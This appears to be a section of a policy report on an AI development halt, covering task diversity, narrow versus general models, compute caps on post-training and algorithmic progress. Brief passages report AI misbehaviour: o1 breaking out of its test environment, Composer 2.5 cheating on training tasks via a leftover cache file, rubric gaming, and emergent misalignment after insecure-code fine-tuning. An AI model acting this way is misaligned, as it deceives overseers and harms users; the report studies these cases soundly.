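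Counting the tasks in a pile of web pages is hopeless, so Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied variety on a toy problem where they could count them. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x (also eight numbers) with an answer:

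y = w · x + noise

A small Transformer had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The team trained it on tasks from a fixed pool of values of w, then tested it on values outside the pool. They repeated the experiment with pools of different sizes.

A model can do well in training by memorizing. It stores every task in the pool, checks which ones fit the examples, and averages them with the weights

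weight of stored task ∝ exp( −(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here. Or it can calculate w directly from the examples with ridge regression, a standard statistical formula. If w and x were single numbers, the formula would be

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²)

Suppose the pool contains only the tasks w = 1 and w = 3, and the new task is w = 2.5, with the examples x = 1, y = 2.5 and x = 2, y = 5. The stored task w = 3 fits these examples so much better than w = 1 that it gets practically all the weight, so the memorizer predicts 9 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates w = 12.5 / 5.25 ≈ 2.4 and predicts 7.1, which is closer to the correct answer of 7.5.

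With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the Transformer behaved like the memorizer, excellent on tasks from the pool and poor on new ones. With larger pools, its answers moved toward ridge regression. The most surprising result was that, below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made the model memorize more, while above it the extra examples made its answers more like ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, the model solved new tasks as well as ridge regression did, even though it had seen about 3,900 sequences from each training task and memorizing those tasks would have given it a lower training error.

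A smaller Transformer crossed over sooner, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, probably because it had less room to memorize. Harder problems needed more tasks, roughly in proportion to the length of w. The threshold was about 16,000 tasks when w had 8 numbers, 33,000 when it had 16, and 66,000 when it had 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of w, so the model was clearly not succeeding by having seen nearly every task.

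A compute-based halt would not restrict this kind of research. The larger Transformer had about 1.6 million parameters, and by the rule of thumb a standard training run used about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 1/250,000 of the approval threshold in the MIRI draft.

The test problems in these experiments were new only in a limited sense, though. Each was still a linear regression, with w drawn from the same normal distribution as the pool. The experiments did not test whether the model could fit a curve or write a sentence.

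### More tasks, or more different ones

Later experiments suggest that a single threshold is too simple an account. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on three toy problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. When trained on an intermediate number of tasks, the models first learned to solve new ones, but with further training they lost that ability and relied on memorization instead.

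Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizer is more accurate on the training tasks, but it has to store all of them, so it grows more complex as tasks are added, while the general rule stays the same size. Training favors the general rule at first, then the memorizer once there is enough data to justify its complexity. Adding tasks delays this switch more than proportionally.

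*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that above a certain number of tasks, about 7,000 in its setting, the model never switches to memorizing. Below that number, the time a model takes to start memorizing a pool of K tasks grows roughly as 1 / (7,000 − K)², so going from 5,000 to 6,000 tasks would quadruple that time. A finite experiment can't fully distinguish "never" from "not for a very long time", but the difference matters only to someone who can afford to keep training.

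A developer also can't tell from the training error which kind of learning is under way. In the theoretical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training error falls steadily regardless of the number of training tasks, but error on new tasks rises when there are few training tasks and falls when there are many.

Variety depends on how much the training tasks differ as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 small models that varied in the number of training tasks (from 4 to 2,048) and in how much those tasks could differ from one another. Models trained on few tasks did badly on all new ones. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks of the same sort but failed on tasks outside that range. Only models trained on many widely differing tasks did well on both, though to some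 extent having more tasks made up for smaller differences between them, and vice versa.

This fits AdA's failure to use objects as tools. AdA trained on an enormous number of different tasks in XLand, but all of them were built from the same few kinds of objects and rules.

So the evidence supports a version of the first explanation in which text has a large advantage. Web pages differ in subject, purpose and form, while simulated tasks differ mostly in their details. Only video comes close to text's variety, which is a reason to watch video models more carefully than game agents. But the experiments used tiny models on problems with a known best answer. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, or how much people's requests to language models differ from the training data. We can't infer from the experiments how much variety a robot or video model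 would need, or whether any threshold exists.

### Drexler's case for narrow services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from what people want AI to do, such as translate a document, design a spacecraft or care for a patient. None of these services needs every ability, and AI can also do the work of developing new ones. Drexler therefore expected growing collections of specialized systems, including systems that build and test other systems, and he called the end point "Comprehensive AI Services". The collection would be as capable as any single general AI, but no part of it would need to be general or to improve itself.

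He also sketched how the parts might work together. Software assigns each request and each service a position in a mathematical space, where similar tasks are close together, and sends the request to the nearest service. If no service is near enough, the request goes to a slower one that develops a new service.

The main argument for specialization is that most bodies of knowledge have little to do with each other. A company gains nothing by having its organic chemists learn financial management, and it can train chemists and accountants at the same time. Drexler thought this would also apply to machines. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge.

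OpenAI announced GPT-2 the following month. Large language models now do roughly what Drexler found hard to imagine, and this part of his case has held up worst. Training one network on everything turned out to be an efficient way to teach it both chemistry and accounting, since both depend on language, arithmetic and explanation. His best evidence for specialization was a 2017 translation network with thousands of small "expert" parts, which came to handle different aspects of language without anyone assigning them. That design has spread, but inside general models such as DeepSeek-V3.

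Drexler's account is more accurate about how people use AI. GPT-6.2, for example, relied on specialized models to finish and select its protein designs. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the central claim that people can steer very capable AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own aims.

Drexler's 2019 report should not be read as a plan for a halt, partly because of translation, his main example of a safe and bounded service. He expected translators to improve with training on very large and broad collections of text, and with deep knowledge of fields from history to engineering. The finished product might only translate, but training it would look much like training a language model and would face the same limit under a compute cap.

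The other difficulty is that the services depend on automated AI research, which some proposals for a halt would restrict. Drexler saw no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he thought powerful services would make general agents easier to build. Because many people want such agents, he expected someone to build them unless others actively prevented it.

### Why tools turn into agents

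In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued against a related idea, Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and leaves the driving to the user. Such a "tool" gives answers but, unlike an agent, doesn't act on them.

Gwern's economic argument is that people become the bottleneck. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the program gets faster, the supervisor costs more and more in lost trades. Most customers also want advice only as a means to a result, such as reaching a destination or getting an invoice paid, so a product that takes the last step will outsell one that leaves it to them.

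The second argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more than one that receives a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman only through self-play. Expert records also have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no examples of how to recover from them. An agent can also choose not to act and do only what the tool would have done, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

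That last step is weaker than it seems because it compares the best possible systems and ignores the computation needed to train them. Gwern grants that agents can need far more of it. The essay also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Language models support this view, since they learned most of what they know by predicting fixed text and were then trained with reinforcement learning to use it.

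A halt needs to treat agency and generality separately, because a system can have either one without the other. AlphaZero is an agent that can only play board games, while GPT-3 had broad knowledge but no goals. A weather model that decided where to release the next weather balloon would be an agent in Gwern's sense, but its abilities would still be limited to weather. Gwern's argument gives no reason to think that narrow tools become general by acting as agents.

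But the economic pressure could lead people to add general capability by connecting specialized tools to general models. The cheapest way to make a specialized tool act by itself is now to have a language model run it, as Anthropic did with Claude and protein-design software. The more a laboratory or factory wants its exempt tools to finish jobs unattended, the more it will want a general model to run them.

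*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anybody wants that. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a fair warning about models like o1, but o1 was a general model from the start, so the example is weak evidence about protein or weather models.

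### A contest between specialist and generalist

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes an unusually direct comparison, because OpenAI built both models. One is o1-ioi, a version of o1 that the company prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for high-school students. The other is o3, OpenAI's next general reasoning model.

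OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Its engineers also designed a contest strategy by hand. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. Then they ran the programs on 256 test inputs that the model had also written, and grouped those that gave the same outputs. They chose which programs to submit using a scoring formula tuned on earlier Olympiads.

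On CodeForces, a site that rates competitive programmers, OpenAI measured the effect of each addition in simulated contests.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile of human competitors | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd | Not reported |
| The same, minus programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th | Not reported |
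| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th | 213 |
| o3 (early versions) | 2724 | 99.8th | 395.64 |

At the Olympiad, with ten hours and at most 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average, so its strategy for choosing submissions added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no such strategy, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360, because the model had often written a good program that the software failed to pick.

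OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems under the same 50-submission limit. It gave the model each full problem, collected 1,024 attempts, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. With this simple selection rule, o3 scored 395.64 points. In training, o3 had learned its own version of the hand-built testing. When an answer was hard to check, it would write a slow but reliable program and compare its outputs with those of its faster solution.

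The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, because o3 was also newer and had much more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the Olympiad had seen more recent data. A better test would also have run o3 with o1-ioi's strategy. And o1-ioi was less narrow than AlphaZero, since it was a general model that was then specialized.

Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points, and the next general model scored another 510 points higher. While new general models keep arriving, a team that specializes an old one gets a lead that lasts for months. If a halt stopped new general models, the specialized version would stay ahead.

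*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) applies a hand-built strategy called GenCluster to gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. GenCluster generates a large number of programs, groups them by behavior, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, which is close to what OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. With it, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight model to reach a gold-medal score at the IOI, on the 2025 problems. Hand-built strategies were therefore still useful after o3, and they can improve the results of a model that isn't the best available without using any compute that a training cap would count.

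Specialized systems still beat general models outright at some tasks, as Paimon did at the physical tasks in RoboColiseum. General models tend to win when they can write the answer as text or code and check it before committing to it. They do worse when the answer is a continuous movement and a mistake can't be undone.

### Bad code and unrelated questions

A striking example of narrow training with broad effects involves behavior rather than skill. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open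 model specialized for programming.

The comparison datasets help explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the conversation presented the code as educational. So the context in which the assistant gave the flawed code must have mattered. Training probably made the model more like an assistant who would secretly give a customer dangerous code and who would also behave badly elsewhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the process as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training.

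Either way, the model had this breadth before the fine-tuning. It could already hold a conversation about marriage or politics, and it had learned something about what a malicious assistant is like. The fine-tuning changed which of its existing behaviors came out. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on broken genes would presumably make it write more broken genes, but it has no other subject on which it could start behaving badly.

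The result also shows that a model's label can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers built it for programming, and a regulator might well have classed it as specialized, but it had enough general ability that training on bad code changed how it answered questions about other things.

### What the starting point decides

A system that learns one field from random parameters gains only the abilities its training data requires. It may solve new problems within that field very well, as the regression models did above the threshold, but making it larger or training it for longer doesn't extend its abilities beyond what the variety in the data supports. With too few tasks, longer training makes it generalize worse.

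Narrow training of a general model changes abilities the model already has, so it can affect performance on any subject. Training on logic riddles improved one model's mathematics, training on games made SIMA 2 worse at science, and training on insecure code changed how models answered everyday questions. If a narrow training run changes performance on unrelated subjects, that is good evidence that the underlying model is general. The absence of such changes doesn't show that a model is narrow, because a careful developer can train a general model in one field without changing its other scores.

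Some training falls between these cases, such as AlphaProof's initial training on code and mathematical text. A model trained from scratch on all public code would be even harder to classify. Public code comes with comments, manuals and arguments between programmers, and it encodes the rules of banks, hospitals and airlines. The toy experiments suggest that somewhere between a single narrow field and the whole web, a model shifts from memorizing its training data to solving new problems, but they can't be used to predict where that happens for real data. A regulator could classify the code model only by training it, or letting someone else train it, and then testing what it could do.

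## How far could existing frontier models be improved by training them for one field?

During a halt on new general-purpose models, the existing ones would stay in service, and companies would want to keep improving them in fields such as programming, medicine and law. The MIRI draft allows further training of existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP per run, a tenth of its cap on new models. DeepSeek used roughly that much, perhaps two or three times more, to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. In 2026 the coding company Cursor used about 90 times as much to specialize an open-weight model in programming.

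### How developers train a model for a field

Developers often begin by continuing the model's pretraining, mostly on text from the field, such as court decisions or source code. They then fine-tune it on supervised examples and usually finish with reinforcement learning, using tasks and rewards from the field.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, followed this order for its Composer 2 model, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team started from Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The team continued pretraining it on mostly code, trained it briefly on supervised examples, and then had it practice programming tasks inside a copy of Cursor's own product. This last stage rewarded code that was correct, concise and well engineered,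 and penalized spending too much effort on easy tasks.

To check that the extra pretraining was worthwhile, the team gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, then trained them all with identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned more reward.

Programming is an unusually easy field in which to reward a model because software can run its answers. To train the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor had agents delete features from working programs, and the model had to rebuild them until the programs' tests passed. This method can produce a nearly endless supply of tasks, though the model learned to cheat at some of them. In one case, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it recovered part of the deleted code by decoding a leftover cache file.

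Few questions in medicine or law have answers that a program can check. Developers can instead train a reward model on people's judgments, but when DeepSeek tried this, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. Developers can also have a second model grade each answer against a checklist, called a rubric. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, cites recent work on rubrics, including a study of how models learn to game them. A fixed amount of compute will therefore probably improve a model more in programming and mathematics than in medicine.

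### What 10^23 FLOP buys

The MIRI draft counts any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, so a long stretch of continued pretraining falls under the same limit as a day of fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues wanted a separate limit for post-training because many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and already have public weights. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but the drafters think it feasible to prevent large changes to them.

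For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

10^23 / (2.2 × 10^11) ≈ 450 billion tokens

That is about 3% of the text V3 saw in pretraining, but nearly four times the collection of mathematical text behind DeepSeekMath.

For reinforcement learning, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 for generating it and 6 for training on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts another 2 for checking the model against a reference copy, as GRPO does. The table shows how many tokens the limit allows under each way of counting. The last column is for a model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

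| What the count includes | FLOP per active parameter per token | Tokens allowed, 37 billion active | Tokens allowed, 3 billion active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training only | 6 | 450 billion | 5.6 trillion |
| Training and writing the attempts | 8 | 340 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| Both, plus the reference copy | 10 | 270 billion | 3.3 trillion |

Choosing a model with few active parameters therefore allows more training within the compute limit than any accounting trick would. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens while training R1. A developer could have the smaller Qwen model generate more tokens than that in training and stay within the limit, but would be starting from a weaker model.

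The limit is also cheap to reach. Reaching it would take about 28,000 hours on an H100 chip at full speed, which would cost about $70,000 at the April 2026 rental price of $2.49 an hour that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses. At a more realistic third of full speed, it would cost about $210,000.

Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities under the draft, would take 73 days at full speed. After the first week the owner would break the rules by passing 10^22 FLOP without approval, but inspectors would have no routine way of noticing. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, while V3's weights take up around 670 even at one byte each and ordinary training needs several times the space of the weights.

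A method called LoRA avoids much of this by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight tests from 57.0 to 58.8 when it changed every weight, and to 58.2 with LoRA.

### Published runs against the limit

Most academic experiments use far less compute than the limit. *SFT-then-RL* puts runs that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics at 7 to 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit. DeepScaleR, another small reasoning project, took 3,800 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips and cost about $4,500.

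Outsiders can now train a model for one field with little preparation. The release accompanying *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) includes a 9-billion-parameter model, practice environments with automatic checkers, and the training software. Its developers report substantial gains from training the model in one field at a time. A user could train the model on about 140 billion tokens of its attempts at tasks before needing approval.

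R1 is the most informative case because DeepSeek published its hardware hours. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, 512 Nvidia H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Including the preparation of supervised examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. At the chip's full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, this comes to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

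Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so R1-Zero's run probably used between one and three times the limit of 10^23 FLOP. It would have fit under the limit only if the chips averaged less than 28% of full speed. Erdil's earlier estimates for the reinforcement learning, 6 × 10^23 FLOP and about $1 million, now look too high.

The big commercial projects of 2026 use far more compute. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That base model, Kimi K2.5, descends from Kimi K2, which Moonshot pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). By the rule of thumb, that pretraining took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put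 Cursor's share at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart in which Cursor's own training makes up 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, with K2 and K2.5 at 7.5% each. By the same arithmetic, Cursor's training used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both results depend on what Cursor counted and could easily be off by a factor of two.

| Training of an existing model | FLOP | Compared with the 10^23 limit |
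| --- | --- | --- |
| 7-billion-parameter Qwen, mathematics | 7 to 9 × 10^19 | Less than a thousandth |
| R1's 800,000 supervised examples, 2 to 3 passes | 2 to 3 × 10^21 | 2% to 3% |
| DeepScaleR | At most 4 × 10^21 | At most 4% |
| R1, final reinforcement learning | At most 1.5 × 10^23 | At most 1.5 times |
| R1-Zero | At most 3.6 × 10^23 | At most 3.6 times |
| Composer 2 | About 9 × 10^24 | 90 times |
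| Composer 2.5 | About 3.4 × 10^25 | 340 times |

### What the training achieved

R1 improved enormously on V3 for the compute its training used. The score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%, and the estimated rating on Codeforces, the competitive programming site, rose from 1134 to 2029. But V3 had never had long reasoning training, and the leading models of late 2026 have already had a great deal, so another 10^23 FLOP would surely improve them less than it improved V3. Nobody has published a careful measurement of how much less.

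Composer 2 shows what a much larger budget can add to a model that could already reason. The table gives percentage scores from Cursor's own tests, with any score published by the model's developer in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
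| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, specialization closed most of the gap between an open-weight model, Kimi, and one of OpenAI's best models at the time. On the two public tests, the gain depends on which score is used for Kimi. Compared with Moonshot's own score for Kimi, Composer 2 gained less than a point on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing. Composer 2 was trained in the same software that Cursor used for testing, so part of its 25-point gain on CursorBench is probably familiarity with Cursor's tools. That familiarity is useful to Cursor's customers, but it is a smaller achievement than a large improvement in programming ability.

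Still, Cursor's training seems to have done more than make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, because the average score and the best score from several attempts both kept rising throughout the run. In the AIME experiment with 1,024 tries per problem, by contrast, Qwen solved fewer problems after reinforcement learning than before. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* similarly calls the effect "sparse policy selection, not capability learning" in its subtitle. Perhaps the earlier experiments were too small to teach new solutions, in which case a limit of 10^23 FLOP would hold back the more worrying kind of improvement, but one company's internal curves aren't enough to establish this.

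Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, with 63 points to 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus at its highest setting. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it also announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had invested more visibly than any other company in specializing someone else's model, but it evidently expected more from a new one.

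Older results in medicine support the same conclusion. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4 by prompting it carefully, without fine-tuning it for medicine.

In law, for example, continued pretraining can quickly use up the budget. SaulLM-141B, a legal model from 2024, started as a general model from the French company Mistral and was pretrained further on about 540 billion tokens of legal text. The model has 39 billion active parameters, so a single pass over that text takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. To stay within the budget, a similar project would have to drop a fifth of its text or use a smaller model.

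### What field training does to other abilities

Recent results mostly show that training a model in one field changes its other abilities only slightly, with more gains than losses. This weakens one argument for allowing such training during a halt, which is that every specialized version would be less general than the model it came from. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities* trained separate copies of an assistant model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics alone and on science alone.

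| Test | What it measures | Before | After mathematics | After science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | Contest mathematics | 53.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 57.2 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 59.6 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| BFCL v3 | Using software tools | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.2 |

Training on mathematics helped with science almost as much as training on science did. Neither helped much with programming, and the only score in the table that fell was tool use, by 0.8 points. These changes are far smaller than those in the Qwen3-14B experiments, which began from a base model.

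*ROSS* (2026) tested a further training stage, in which a model that has finished reinforcement learning in one field learns again from its own attempts. After this stage in programming, the model scored 1.8 points lower on AIME 2025 but 1.6 points higher on AIME 2026 and 2.7 points higher on a third mathematics contest. After the same stage in mathematics, every score measured outside mathematics improved. These changes are relative to the model just before this stage, so they exclude any harm from the reinforcement learning itself.

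R1 also scored higher than V3 on most general tests, gaining 12 points on GPQA and 8 on MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many academic subjects. It scored lower than V3 at following instructions (83.3% against 86.1%) and on short factual questions in Chinese (63.7% against 68.0%). DeepSeek trained R1 on several kinds of task, so it isn't a pure example of training for one field, but mathematics and code made up about 92% of the tokens in its supervised examples.

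Cursor has published only coding results for Composer 2, the largest example, so they don't show whether the model kept its general abilities. Exam scores can also miss side effects, such as the broad misbehavior of models fine-tuned on insecure code. But a frontier model trained for medicine would very likely remain a capable general model. An exemption for medical technology, written with diagnostic software in mind, could therefore cover a stronger version of a general-purpose model.

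### Programming and AI research

Programming needs stricter treatment than medicine or law because the people who build AI models would use the specialized model themselves, and because programming overlaps with AI research. The sample task that Cursor published from CursorBench involves a bug in a program that apparently scores AI models' attempts at tasks, a step in reinforcement learning. Cursor also reports that developers increasingly give its agents jobs such as monitoring experiments and analyzing data. A model that practices these tasks is practicing much of the computer work that AI researchers do.

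A developer could also train a model directly for AI research, where many results are easy to score. For example, the reward could be how much faster a small network learns after the model edits the network's training code. MIRI's explanation of its thresholds singles out this ability because a ban on AI research would be harder to verify if many people had models that could do the research for them.

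The draft's compute limits are no tighter for AI research than for medicine. Inspectors could refuse to approve a run above 10^22 FLOP, but the draft's list of approved techniques covers only the training method, so a run that used a standard algorithm to teach AI research would pass that check. A smaller run would face no review and could include about 680,000 coding attempts of 50,000 tokens each by a model the size of V3. The draft's separate restrictions on AI research would probably cover such a project, but they could be enforced only if someone discovered it.

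### What counts toward the limit

Read literally, the draft's limit applies to each run, so a company could train a model with just under 10^23 FLOP, declare the run finished and start another on the result. Ten such runs would add up to nearly 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could argue that a chain of runs is one process, because the definition of a training run covers "any computational process" that optimizes a model's parameters, including large searches over training settings. Applying the limit to the total FLOP used for a model and everything derived from it would be clearer, and would also cover runs too small to need approval. A private cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed could complete about 50 of those in a year, for a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

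Splitting the work by field is a subtler way to stay under a limit on the size of training runs. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities* trained five copies of one small model, each in a single field, and then trained one model to imitate all five. The largest of these six runs took 1,824 chip-hours, while training one model on every field at once took 3,042. Splitting nearly doubled the total compute but cut the largest run by 40%, and a company close to the limit might accept that trade. Each run would look like modest work on mathematics or science, but the final model would be better in all of the fields.

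A company could also move work out of the training run by having an existing model write millions of solutions, then fine-tuning on the correct ones. It could describe generating the solutions as ordinary use of the model, which the draft doesn't cap. DeepSeek made about 600,000 of R1's supervised examples by this kind of filtering, and training on the full set took at most 3% of the limit.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would close most of these gaps by counting everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned versions, data preparation and the training of any teacher model whose answers the new model learns from. They would require itemized reports that auditors can check, but would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show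 that the work adds no capability.

The hardest question is whether to count the compute used to train the base model. Casper and colleagues would exclude open models that a developer downloads for free, because nobody can reliably trace their full history and everybody else has them too. To stop a company from releasing its own half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest counting any model the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months. Under these principles, Cursor's total for Composer 2 would include its own 9 × 10^24 FLOP but not the 3 × 10^24 FLOP Moonshot used to train the base model.

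Under a halt, this exemption would be dangerous without a separate limit on further training, because everyone would start from the strongest free model. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, had a second threshold for further training of models already over the first, and the MIRI draft's 10^23 limit serves the same purpose. Such a limit works only if inspectors know which model a run started from. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and the public learned of the connection because users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation.

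## How much could exempt research speed up general AI?

A cap on training compute gets weaker every year if the same amount of compute keeps producing more capable models. Exempt research could weaken the cap faster by producing ideas that reduce the compute needed for general-purpose training. Specialized systems could also improve the chips and software that general models run on. The ideas are the bigger worry. The best-documented gain from AI-written software, at Google, was a cut of about 1% in training time, while estimates of overall gains in training efficiency range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Nobody has estimated how much of that progress comes from the kinds of work a halt would exempt.

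### How fast training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level and a new method needs C / f, the gain is f. Despite its name, algorithmic progress includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

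The threefold-a-year figure behind the MIRI draft comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to past language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3). That works out at 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. Three years into a halt, a run at the cap would then be worth

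10^24 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

by the standards of the day the halt began. The two ends of the confidence interval give about 6 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^26.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale of ability, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate before a run at the cap could match the largest runs of 2025, which used about 500 times as much compute.

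| Estimate | Gain per year | Value of a 10^24 run after three years | Years to match the largest 2025 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^27 | 2.7 |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.5 |

All four estimates are for a world in which companies research general models as hard as they can, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a halt. They are also less reliable than they look. Ho points out that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two networks are not that different. Ho also accepts a criticism that the 2024 method wrongly assumed every lab had equally good software at any given time, which could have made its growth rate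 wrong by as much as a factor of nine.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates threefold a year, but bases this on the falling price of running models. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against being reassured by such agreement, because the estimates measure different things.

Some of the fastest rates are probably due in large part to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Estimates normally count only the compute used to train the small model, so the gain looks enormous. During a halt, distillation could help a model under the cap catch up with the strongest models already in service, but it couldn't do much to help the model surpass them. The 60-fold rate may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly small models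 would close that gap, but it is of little use for predicting progress afterward.

### What past innovations cost to develop

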